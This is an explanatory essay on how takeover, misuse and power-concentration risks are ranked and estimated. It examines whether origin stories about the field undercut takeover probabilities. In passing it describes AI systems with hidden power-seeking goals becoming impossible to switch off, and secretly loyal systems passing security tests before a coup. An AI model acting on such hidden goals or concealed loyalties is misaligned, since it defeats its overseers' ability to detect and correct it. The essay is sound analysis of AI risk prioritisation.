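# What debunking explanations of AI takeover concern explain: the emphasis on takeover or its probability

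## Takeover estimates, the emphasis on takeover, and debunking arguments

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize lasting control from humans. People who work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI have for years given takeover more attention than the other possible catastrophes. Some observers explain this emphasis by the field's history and sociology: who founded it, who joined later, and what other people were already working on. Such an explanation can suggest that takeover is also less probable than the worriers think. Whether that suggestion is fair depends on whether the explanation accounts for the attention takeover gets or the probability people assign to it, which are easy to confuse.

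### Three dangers

*Loss of control*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, describes one way a takeover could happen. In this scenario, a company builds a system that can do roughly the work of a human, and employers want so much of this labour that hundreds of millions of copies are soon running. The original system had a hidden goal of gaining power, so all of its copies have that goal too. At first the copies earn money, do research and speed up robotics, and many people conclude that the risk has passed or was never real. By the time the copies act on their goal, they do most of the economy's work, nobody can switch them off without an economic collapse, and they may have weapons of their own invention. Humans permanently lose control, whether or not they survive.

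Misuse is different in that people deliberately use an AI to cause mass harm, and the AI does what they ask. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* treats biological weapons as the main worry. For example, a state weapons programme might use an AI system to help design a virus that spreads faster than natural ones and kills a larger share of the people it infects, and someone might then release it. Terrorists might do the same. 80,000 Hours thinks they are less likely to have a powerful enough AI, since large companies and governments will probably control the best systems, but they could steal a model, get round its safeguards, or use one that its developer has published for anyone to run.

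The last outcome is power concentration, in which a very small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* illustrates it with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, brings all American AI development under one secret council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's software. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and controls most of the tax base. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, but the council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems, predict disaster, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives of the two firms control what the other council members get to read. They could seize power openly but don't need to, because every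 major decision already goes their way.

AI takeover differs from power concentration in whose goals win, the AI systems' own or those of a few people. The means are largely the same. A huge AI workforce that no outsider can inspect would be about equally useful to a scheming AI and a scheming executive, and 80,000 Hours points out that some of the dynamics that could let AI systems seize power could also let the humans who control them do so. It describes AI systems with "secret loyalties", which appear to work as intended while covertly serving one person or a small group. Outsiders might find it hard to tell such a system from one with a hidden goal of its own. People who worry about power concentration also differ in what they fear. According to *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post that introduced 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem, some mostly fear the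 head of an AI company, some a head of state, and others economic forces that would empower a few people who never set out to rule.

### What is on record: a ranking and a probability

"Emphasis" here means the attention, money and staff that a danger receives compared with other dangers. There is decent evidence that takeover has received the most emphasis, at least in the community that 80,000 Hours advises. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) says that the organisation has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and that for most of that time its profile of those risks was mainly about AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. The organisation added a profile on AI-enabled power grabs, near the top of the list, only in that update. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) gives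 a numbered version of the list, with power-seeking AI systems first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. 80,000 Hours has since renamed the takeover profile "Loss of control", and it still comes first among the "core problems" in the site menu, while catastrophic AI misuse comes last among the "emerging priorities". That placement somewhat understates the organisation's interest in misuse, because engineered pandemics, the worst thing a misuser might cause, are listed separately among the core problems.

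The two problems differ more in headcount than in ranking. 80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people" at a handful of organisations who work on reducing the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and of even fewer who do so full time. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, the research meant to give AI systems the right goals and to contain them if that fails. That would be roughly twenty or thirty people working on alignment and control for each person working on power concentration. The "Loss of control" profile gives a larger figure, a few thousand people, but it covers all major AI risks, not just takeover.

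None of these numbers is a probability. 80,000 Hours favours problems that are large in scale, neglected by others, and solvable, according to the criteria Small Wars Journal reprints with the list. A fairly improbable danger could therefore come first if it were bad enough and if extra people could do something about it. A problem also ranks higher if too few people are working on it. That is why 80,000 Hours could say in 2025 that working on power grabs might matter even more than working on takeover, while saying it was unsure how likely or severe power grabs were.

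The small number of people working on power concentration is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the field thinks the danger is remote, or that nobody yet knows what more people should do about it. 80,000 Hours calls the problem among the most pressing in the world, but still advises most people to keep it in mind for now instead of working on it directly, because the thinking is at an early stage and badly executed plans could backfire.

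Another kind of record is a statement of what may be called the level, which is the probability that a danger comes about, regardless of how probable the other dangers are. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and reports that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought the risks from current systems were low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). He was worried about superintelligence, AI far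 more capable than people, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for it.

Hubinger's figure is for extinction, and the probability of takeover could be higher or lower. The AI copies in the scenario above might take control but leave humans alive, either confined or ignored, and a human group might kill everyone with an engineered virus without any AI taking over. The remark about alignment suggests that he had mainly misaligned AI in mind. If so, most of his 10% is probably lethal takeover, and a takeover estimate would also have to include takeovers that people survive. But this is an inference from the context, as he did not divide the number up.

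Other people's estimates are far from Hubinger's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading AI researchers give odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more for some form of AI catastrophe. 80,000 Hours cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38% on average, and AI experts put it at 3%. The questions and dates differ, so the numbers are not exactly comparable. Still, a reader can reasonably ask why Hubinger's estimate is above 10% rather than well below 1%, and that question is separate from how many people work on each problem.

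### Origin stories and debunking arguments

A direct way to dispute an estimate like Hubinger's is to argue about AI, as Franzen (2026) does in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Franzen, a technology journalist, thinks that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other powerful AI systems to fight back with. He sees a much higher risk in humans using AI to hurt other humans. These claims may be wrong. The first assumes that intelligence brings good values with it, which is a large part of what the alignment researchers doubt. But the claims are about the danger itself, so if they hold up, they are reasons to lower the estimate.

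The other way is to talk about the people who hold the estimate. An origin story is an account of what caused people to hold a belief or emphasize a danger. Every belief has one, including true beliefs, so an origin story is not by itself an objection. It becomes a debunking argument when someone concludes from it that the belief deserves less confidence.

Suppose a woman believes that a certain cough syrup works, and believes it only because she saw it advertised. This origin story casts doubt on her belief only if we add a second premise, that the company would have run the same advertisement whether or not the syrup worked. In a country that allowed advertisements only for medicines that had passed a proper trial, relying on the advertisement would be a rather good way to find out whether the syrup worked.

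Some numbers help. Suppose that before she saw the advertisement she gave the syrup a 30% chance of working, as she would any cough syrup, and that afterwards she gave it 90%. The rule for changing one's mind on new evidence, Bayes' theorem, can be put in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{works}\mid \text{ad})}{P(\text{fails}\mid \text{ad})}=\frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{fails})}\times\frac{P(\text{ad}\mid \text{works})}{P(\text{ad}\mid \text{fails})}$$

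If the company would have advertised whether or not the syrup worked, the last fraction is 1, the advertisement is not evidence, and she should go back to 30%. If companies advertise 80% of the syrups that work and 60% of those that do not, the fraction is 4/3, and she should end at about 36%. She has no reason to go below 30% in either case.

Philosophers call this undercutting, which means removing the support that a piece of evidence gave to a claim without giving evidence that the claim is false. A trial in which the syrup did no better than sugared water would be evidence against the syrup, and could leave her much less confident in it than she was before the advertisement. Learning that the advertisement is worthless can't do that, because good syrups have worthless advertisements as well as bad ones. For the same reason, "you believe it only because of X" does not show that a belief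 is false, even if the explanation is correct. The believer's confidence should return to whatever level the rest of her evidence supports, and she can't work out that level from the origin of her belief alone.

The word "only" also matters. If the woman had read a sound trial of the syrup too, she would have independent grounds, meaning reasons that hold up without the debunked influence. News about the advertising department should then hardly change her view.

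Real cases are seldom as clear-cut. The paper *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* mentions the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who admitted that he accepted the analytic–synthetic distinction (roughly, between statements true by the meanings of their words and statements true because of how the world is) partly because he had studied at Oxford and not at Harvard. An academic philosopher in Cohen's position has arguments for such a view, whereas the woman with the syrup had only a slogan. But at Harvard the opposite arguments might have seemed just as good to him. People who assign a high probability to takeover are in Cohen's position more than in hers. They can give reasons, so a debunker has to say whether the history of their field produced bad reasons, made weak ones look strong, or only determined which subject they would spend their time thinking about.

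The last possibility matters because an advertisement can do that too. Suppose the woman has read the trials of a dozen syrups and found them all about equally good. When someone asks her for a cough remedy, she names the one from the advertisement because it comes to mind first. The advertisement explains why she talks about this syrup more than the other eleven, but not why she thinks it works, so exposing the advertisement's influence would not change her confidence in the syrup.

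An account of how concern about AI takeover arose may explain why people discuss takeover more than misuse, or why some of them think takeover is 10% likely rather than 0.1% likely. It can explain the emphasis without explaining the probability estimates.

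## How attention, share and probability can move separately

Someone who says that the field worries too much about takeover could mean that too many people work on it, that takeover is improbable, or that takeover makes up a smaller share of the total danger from AI than most people worried about it think. People easily mistake the last claim for a claim about how probable takeover is.

### Emphasis, share and level

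While a danger's level is just its own probability, its share is the fraction of the total probability of an AI catastrophe that belongs to it. If the dangers exclude one another, so that at most one of them can happen, the total is the sum of their levels, and

$$\text{share of takeover}=\frac{P(\text{takeover})}{P(\text{takeover})+P(\text{misuse})+P(\text{concentration})}$$

A person who gives takeover a 10% chance, misuse 2% and power concentration 2% has a total of 14%, so takeover's share is 10/14, or about 71%. This share is the probability that an AI catastrophe would be a takeover, given that one happens. It doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Someone whose estimates are 1%, 0.2% and 0.2% also gives takeover a share of 71%, but thinks each danger is a tenth as likely. Two people can also agree that takeover has a 10% chance and disagree about its share. If the first gives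 the remaining dangers 4% in total and the second gives them 40%, takeover's share is about 71% for the first and 20% for the second.

Emphasis can also be a fraction, of headcount or money, so it is easy to confuse with share. But emphasis describes what people do, and it can differ from share for good reasons. In the example, takeover is five times as probable as power concentration, but by 80,000 Hours' figures twenty or thirty times as many people work on it. Someone with these estimates might want to move staff until the ratio was 5 to 1, or might leave them where they are if extra people could not yet do much about power concentration. Neither choice changes any probability immediately, but it might over the years, because people work on a danger to make it less likely. If alignment research succeeds, takeover's level will fall because of the emphasis it received.

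The same group of people can rank risks differently by concern than by expected severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's answers between rounds. The experts estimated how severe each risk would be over the next five years and picked the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth in expected severity. Part of the gap may come from the study's design, because the experts rated severity only for risks they knew about but chose their top concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the experts cared about things the severity scale did not capture. Either way, the experts' stated concerns are not a reliable guide to what they think will happen.

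### What a corrected share leaves open

Suppose someone persuades the person with the 10%, 2% and 2% estimates that takeover's share should be 50%, not 71%. The new share doesn't determine how probable she should think takeover is. It requires only that takeover be as probable as the other dangers combined, and she can revise her estimates to reach it in several ways.

| What she changes | Takeover | Misuse and concentration together | Total | Takeover's share |
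|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 4% | 14% | 71% |
| Raises the other dangers | 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Keeps the total fixed | 7% | 7% | 14% | 50% |
| Lowers takeover only | 4% | 4% | 8% | 50% |

The corrected share fits all three revised rows equally well. It would also fit 15% for takeover and 15% for the other dangers. In that case, she would have become more worried about takeover while agreeing that she had overrated it relative to the rest.

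To decide between the rows, she has to look at why she changed her mind. Learning that AI systems can already help an amateur make a dangerous virus gives her a reason to raise her probability of misuse, but not to change her probability of takeover. If she instead heard a good argument that AI systems rarely acquire hidden goals, she should lower her probability of takeover and leave the others unchanged.

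Keeping the total at 14% makes sense if she settled on the total first. She might have asked how often people have mishandled powerful new technologies, arrived at 14% for AI, and then divided it among the dangers she could think of. Her figure for takeover would then be 71% of 14%, or about 10%, and correcting the share to 50% would lower it to 7%. Someone who reached 10% by thinking about hidden goals and the likely behaviour of advanced AI systems never used a share, so the same correction gives them no particular reason to change their estimate.

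Share and probability can't move entirely independently. The probability of takeover is its share multiplied by the total probability of an AI catastrophe. That total can't exceed 100%, so the probability of takeover can't exceed its share. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a takeover and then accepts that takeover's share is 50%. Even if they regard some AI catastrophe as certain, they can now give takeover a probability of at most 50%, so a claim about proportions alone has lowered their estimate by at least 40 percentage points. The example is plausible, because some people who work on these risks put the overall chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 70% or more.

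In between, the person can keep their estimate for takeover if they assign enough probability to the other dangers. Someone who gives takeover 30% and accepts that its share of the total is 50% must also give the other dangers 30%, which makes the total 60%. That is a high probability to assign to misuse and power concentration just to keep the takeover estimate unchanged. If the estimate for takeover is 1%, the other dangers need only add up to 1%. The share can therefore change freely without changing the probability of takeover only when the total is low.

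Some catastrophes would also prevent later ones. If an engineered virus killed most people next year, there might be no AI companies left to build a system capable of takeover. Suppose the chance of such an early disaster rises from 2% to 20%, while everything known about AI goals stays the same. Takeover can then happen only in the remaining 80% of cases instead of 98%, so an estimate of 10% falls to about 8%, even though the arguments for expecting takeover are as strong as before.

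### A cause that two dangers have in common

The probabilities of two dangers can also change a great deal while the ratio between them stays the same. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a danger that closely parallels takeover. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could replace them would remove that check. A head of state could staff the army with machines loyal only to him, or the leaders of an AI project could reserve for their own use systems that surpass human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking. One person might then be able to stage a coup with hardly any human supporters, even in an established democracy.

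An AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup both begin with someone building AI that can overpower a state. They differ only in whose goals the AI then serves.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) gives reasons to take the common step seriously. She expects countries to depend increasingly on AI to defend themselves against other people's AI, until every military relies on it completely. If the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. But she thinks the situation would be extremely precarious even without misalignment. The leading AI companies are now only months apart, but once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability. Law enforcement and the army might then come to rely on a single company. If that company had trained its AI to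 obey its chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, the AI systems running the government would in effect be double agents.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Let the probability that AI becomes able to overpower states be 0.5. If it does, let the probability of takeover be 0.2 and that of a coup 0.1. Then

$$P(\text{takeover})=0.5\times0.2=10\%\qquad P(\text{coup})=0.5\times0.1=5\%$$

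Now suppose someone shows that AI progress is likely to stall, and the 0.5 becomes 0.25. The probability of takeover falls to 5% and that of a coup to 2.5%. Both have halved, but takeover is still twice as probable as a coup.

Takeover's share of the combined probability of all three dangers is a little less stable. Making a virus may not require an AI that could defeat an army, so misuse could stay at 2% while the other two probabilities halve. Takeover's share would then fall from 10/17, or 59%, to 5/9.5, or 53%, which is a small change compared with the halving of its probability. A sceptic who doubts that AI will ever be powerful enough to defeat an army has a good reason to think takeover improbable, but the same doubt applies equally to coups, so it gives nobody a reason to move staff from one to the other.

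Once powerful AI exists, better alignment could make takeover less likely but a coup more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that people can carry out a plan with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a human, only if it does more or less what they want. A would-be dictator can't use an AI that ignores him to set up a dictatorship. (The paper counts such dictatorships as misuse, but this report counts them as power concentration.)

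The same invented numbers can be split up to include this. Suppose that powerful AI has a 40% chance of being misaligned and that misaligned AI takes over half the time, which gives the 0.2. Aligned AI, with the remaining 60%, leads to a coup one time in six, which gives the 0.1. If researchers halve the chance of misalignment to 20%, takeover falls from 10% to 5%, but a coup rises from 5% to about 6.7%, because more of the powerful systems will obey whoever controls them. The research has reduced the total risk from 15% to 11.7%, and takeover's share of it has dropped from 67% to 43%, making takeover the smaller of the two risks.

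The real size of the effect depends on details that invented numbers can't supply. *Misalignment or misuse?* treats the trade-off as a question to investigate case by case, not as a dilemma provable from the concepts alone. For example, an AI might be obedient enough to help with a coup and still have goals that lead it to turn on the plotters afterwards.

### Estimates that come with conditions

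Published figures for different dangers often can't be compared directly, because they assume different things. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November post for the research organisation Forethought, gives a probability of about 23% that control of the future will pass to a group of fewer than 25 people. This figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people have solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Because of these assumptions, setting it beside a 10% estimate for takeover doesn't show that this outcome is more than twice as likely.

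The second assumption all but rules out takeover, so the 23% applies only to situations where takeover has a probability near zero. To compare the two dangers, we have to multiply the 23% by the probability that both assumptions hold. If superintelligence this century has an 80% chance and alignment, given superintelligence, has a 50% chance, both hold with a probability of 40%, and the 23% becomes 9.2%. If alignment has only a 20% chance, it becomes 3.7%. If takeover has a 10% probability, power concentration in aligned worlds is more probable only if the chance that both assumptions hold is above about 43%. A full estimate would also add the cases in which a small group wins control even though nobody has solved alignment in general, perhaps because its own systems happen to work well enough.

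Estimates that rest on the same conditions are easier to compare. nonplus puts the routes that involve only the leader of an AI company at about 8%, or roughly a third of the 23%, because such a leader would have to get past a government that can see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a top AI company. Someone who wants to know whether to watch presidents or chief executives can compare these figures without deciding how likely superintelligence is. The comparison is rough, though, because the ranges are wide and the figures come from gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

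### Borderline cases

Unlike the dangers described so far, some of the most discussed scenarios are hard to assign to a single kind of danger. Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems would then build the same loyalty into their successors, with no other human knowing. Military robots with this loyalty might pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.

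Whether this case is a takeover or power concentration depends on who counts as the makers, since a takeover requires AI systems with goals their makers did not intend. The chief executive intended the loyalty, but the engineers, the board and the army did not. The case is power concentration if "the makers" means only the chief executive, who gave the order, but it could count as takeover if the term means the company as a whole, at least until he announces himself.

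Suppose someone gives takeover a probability of 10%, including 2 percentage points for scenarios of this kind, and then decides to count those scenarios as power concentration instead. Her estimate for takeover falls from 10% to 8%, her estimate for power concentration rises from 2% to 4%, and her third estimate stays at 2%. Takeover's share of the total falls from 71% to 57%, and power concentration's rises from 14% to 29%. Yet she still expects the same events with the same probabilities. Anyone who compares estimates from two people, or from the same person in different years, has to check that the labels still cover the same events.

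Cases that mix human and AI takeover may be common. *New 80k problem profile* describes two complaints about separating the two. One is that most scenarios will involve both humans and AI systems seeking power, so it will be hard to tell at the time which kind of takeover is under way. The other is that the distinction hardly matters, because either way people have lost most of the value of the future. If that is right, the combined risk matters much more than each kind's share of it. But this argument works only if the two outcomes are about equally bad. Some people think a world under a human dictator would be much better than one under AI systems indifferent to us, while others suspect it could be worse.

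### What surveys have asked

Researchers have estimated shares directly in at least one survey. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent it to 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to imagine that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, meaning extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and divide 100% among five scenarios and a sixth option, "other scenarios". The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%.

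Three of the five scenarios involved powerful misaligned AI systems taking control of the future, and the median for these three together was 50%. That is more than the sum of their separate medians, which is at most 37.5%. This can happen when people disagree about which scenario is likely. Suppose three people each put 60% on a different scenario and 5% on each of the other two. The median for every scenario is then 5%, although all three people put 70% on the group. The 2021 respondents did disagree a good deal. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. They also weren't very confident in their answers, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

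Sixty-nine percent of respondents also said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario, named after Nick Bostrom's book and built on a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, since their first year in the field. This need not mean they had lost faith in the classic takeover story. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noted that they might have come to think other scenarios more likely to happen first. A researcher who once gave the scenario a probability of 4% and all other scenarios combined 4% would have given it a 50% share of the total. If the others later rose to 12%, its share would fall to 25%, even if its own probability stayed at 4%.

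The answers also depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. The survey's definition included any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Taken literally, that covers a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. Respondents who read the definition literally would have given takeover a smaller share than those who did not, even if they all agreed on how likely every event was. The choice of scenarios listed in the survey may also have influenced the answers.

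The survey is now five years old, and its results are no guide to what researchers think in late 2026. More recent surveys measure different things. For each risk, Saeri and colleagues had experts divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are, power centralization 18% and misaligned AI about 17%. These figures can't be read as the shares of total risk that come from misuse, power concentration and takeover, because the risks overlap. The experts gave at least 10% to 18 of the 24 risks, which adds up to at least 180%, and one risk, dangerous capabilities, covers harm from both malicious people and misaligned systems. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, which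 is needed to turn the separate figures into shares. Their threshold for catastrophe, such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, is also far below a lasting loss of human control.

A February 2026 survey of people attending a summit on existential risk covered emphasis instead. Of the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, 43 wanted more resources to go to preventing humans from using AI to take over. Respondents leaned very slightly towards fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. These answers show which way respondents would like the emphasis to move, but not that they think human takeover is more probable, since they might just think that too few people work on it. They could also have read the question as being about which efforts should grow or about how to divide a fixed budget,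 and wanting more for one danger implies wanting less for another only on the second reading.

### Decisions that need ratios and decisions that need levels

A funder can divide a fixed budget for reducing AI risk without knowing how probable each danger is in absolute terms. Saeri and colleagues cite a general risk management standard for allocating effort in proportion to each risk's expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by its severity. If takeover, misuse and power concentration are equally bad and have probabilities of 10%, 2% and 2%, takeover gets 71% of the money. It still gets 71% if all three are ten times less probable. A wiser funder would also compare how much an extra dollar reduces each danger. Some projects don't require even a comparison. A method for finding secret loyalties in AI systems might also find hidden goals that nobody put there, and so help against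 both coups and takeover.

When a policy reduces one danger but increases another, the right choice can also depend on the ratio of their probabilities. Cotra considers trying to keep several AI companies level with one another, so that no single company becomes too powerful. But a tighter race leaves each company less time for alignment and control, which makes takeover more likely. Suppose such a policy would raise the chance of takeover by a tenth and halve the chance of power concentration. With takeover at 10% and concentration at 2%, the policy adds one percentage point of takeover risk and removes one of concentration risk, so it breaks even. It also breaks even at 1% and 0.2%. But if both dangers were at 5%, it would add half a point and remove two and a half. Overrating takeover's share of the risk could therefore lead someone to wrongly reject the policy, while exaggerating all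 the dangers by the same factor would not change the decision.

Deciding whether to slow AI development down means weighing less danger against getting the benefits of AI sooner, rather than choosing which danger to reduce. Suppose that a delay would halve every AI risk, and that a government considers the harm from delaying benefits, such as cures for diseases, as bad as 2 percentage points of catastrophe risk. The delay is well worth it if the total risk is 14%, because it removes 7 points, but not if the total is 1.4%, because it removes only 0.7 points. Takeover's share of the risk is 71% in both cases, so it doesn't affect the decision.

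Legal thresholds work the same way. According to Saeri and colleagues, many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and would probably make safety measures mandatory. A regulator applying such a rule to AI takeover would need to know whether the probability of takeover was above 10%, and even an accurate ranking of AI dangers would not show that.

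## Why an explanation of "this rather than that" may not explain "this"

Someone who asks why a thing happened usually has an alternative in mind, and an answer that deals with one alternative may be useless for another. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with a story about Willie Sutton, an American bank robber. A priest who hopes to reform Sutton visits him in prison and asks why he robs banks. "That's where the money is," Sutton replies. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton told him why he robbed banks rather than shops. Robbing banks and robbing shops are both robbery, so nothing that separates them can explain why he became a robber. (The real Sutton probably never gave this answer, which Banking Exchange's *The unexpurgated search for Willie Sutton* calls "the quote that never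 was".)

Philosophers call the alternative in such a question the foil, and an explanation of why one thing happened rather than its foil a contrastive explanation. The questions "Why do people worried about AI emphasise takeover rather than misuse?" and "Why do some of them give takeover a 10% chance rather than 0.1%?" have different foils. An origin story might answer the first question well without answering the second at all, much as Sutton's reply does with the questions about his robberies.

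### What a contrastive explanation has to do

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question has a topic, the fact to be explained, and a contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. A good answer favours the topic over the other members of the set. Take his example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the alternative is that Eve ate it, the answer has to be about Adam. If the alternative is that Adam ate a pear, it has to be about apples, and if the alternative is that he gave the apple back, it has to be about eating. "He was hungry" is a fair answer to why he ate the apple rather than giving it back, but a poor one to why he ate an apple rather than a pear, since a pear would have filled him just as well.

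Peter Lipton gave a more exact test in his 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation*, which he called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we have to name something that meets two requirements:

1. It was one of the causes of P.
2. Nothing corresponding to it occurred in the history that ended without Q. (A corresponding event is one that would have been related to Q as the named cause was to P.)

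A standard example is paresis, a brain disease that developed only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. Suppose Smith had syphilis and got paresis, while Jones had neither. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones got paresis, because it was a cause of his illness that Jones lacked. But it doesn't explain why Smith got paresis when most people with syphilis did not. A doctor who knew he had syphilis would still have expected him not to get paresis. So a good explanation of why Smith rather than Jones got the disease can leave it puzzling that Smith got it at all.

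A cause can explain an event against one foil but not another. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, observes that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. The usual foil is the same room a minute earlier, which had oxygen but no spark. If someone instead asks why the spark started a fire here and not in an airless chamber, the oxygen explains the difference and the spark doesn't.

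A contrastive explanation tells us something about the event itself, since it names one of the causes. David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* describes a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. If a sober driver just ahead got round the corner safely, drink may explain why the second driver crashed and the first did not. We then know one cause of the crash, but not how dangerous the corner is.

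### One worry with two foils

Like the example of Adam's apple, "She worries about AI takeover" can have different foils. She might have worried about misuse instead, or worried about takeover much less.

Suppose a student works on takeover and gives it a 10% chance. A reading group that spent a term on takeover and never covered misuse helped cause her interest in takeover, and she never attended a similar group on misuse. That meets the difference condition, so the group explains why she works on takeover rather than misuse. But her friend went to the same meetings and gave takeover a 0.1% chance afterward. Attendance is like the oxygen, because it was present whether the estimate was high or low. To explain why their estimates differ, we would need something else, such as an argument about hidden goals that convinced her but not him.

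Like the emphasis on takeover, its probability is a comparison, but with everything else that could happen, including futures without any AI catastrophe. With the earlier estimates of 10% for takeover and 2% each for misuse and power concentration, the chance of no catastrophe is 86%, about nine times the chance of takeover. Dividing all three estimates by a hundred would leave takeover's share of the total catastrophe risk unchanged, but no catastrophe would then be about a thousand times as likely as takeover.

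Both questions are therefore comparative, but they have different foils. Saying that an origin story explains "only a comparison" doesn't defend a 10% estimate, because the comparison might be between takeover and no catastrophe. For instance, a field might attract people who by temperament can't believe that humanity will avoid catastrophe. That would cast doubt on their estimates for takeover, but it wouldn't explain why they emphasise takeover over misuse, since people with that temperament should expect engineered pandemics as well.

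### The classroom with an admission test

Explaining what a group is like may similarly not explain what its members are like. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a third-grade level. The admission test explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. To explain that, we would have to know about his teachers and parents. Without the test, the room would contain some weaker readers, but Sam would read as well as he does now.

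Sober thought that natural selection resembles the test, because it explains which traits are common in a population but not why any particular organism has its traits. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, states the claim as a contrast. Selection may explain why an organism with a certain trait exists rather than a different organism without it, but according to Sober, it can't explain why that same organism has the trait rather than lacking it.

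An organisation that works on AI takeover may have an admission test of its own, even if nobody designed one. Imagine 1,000 people who have all heard the arguments. A hundred of them give takeover a 10% chance and the other 900 give it 1%, so the average estimate is 1.9%. Few people apply for a job preventing something they consider very unlikely, so the organisation hires 55 people from the first group and 5 from the second. The average estimate among these 60 staff is about 9.3%, nearly five times the average for all 1,000, although nobody has changed their mind.

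An outsider may have raised her own estimate because the people who work on takeover think it fairly likely. Much of their agreement comes from who applied for the jobs, so she should undo part of the increase. The hiring explains why the 55 employees who gave takeover 10% before they applied are colleagues, but not why any of them holds that view, so learning about it gives them no reason to abandon their own arguments. Their colleagues' agreement shouldn't reassure them either, since they would find the same agreement at work however many people outside disagreed.

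Karen Neander objected to Sober that natural selection works cumulatively, not as a single test. An eye evolves in many steps, and at each step selection spreads the variant from which the next improvement can arise. Without that selection, the later steps would probably never have happened. Selection therefore helps explain how eyes came to exist, and so, Neander argued, why an individual animal has them.

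A school would be more like her picture if every year it kept the textbooks that had taught children best and improved on them to write the next year's books. If Sam learned from the latest book, the years of selecting textbooks would be part of the reason he can read.

In 1995 Sober replied that if selection had favoured a different trait, different parents would have reproduced and this organism would never have been born. On his view, selection explains which organism exists but not why that organism has its trait. Philosophers haven't settled the matter. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, contends that Sober's argument depends on a flawed test of what is relevant to an explanation. Helgeson argues that both sides need a theory of when an organism in an alternative history would be the same individual, and that Neander's side has not supplied one. He also thinks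 Sober's opponents can be read charitably as not contradicting him, which suggests that the two sides may be explaining different contrasts.

The problem of identity hardly arises for people who join an organisation. As Helgeson notes, we have no trouble with a thought like "If only I had trained harder, I might have finished that half-marathon", because the person who trains harder has the same past up to that decision. Likewise, if an employee had turned down the job, she would still be the same person, so we can ask what she would now think about takeover.

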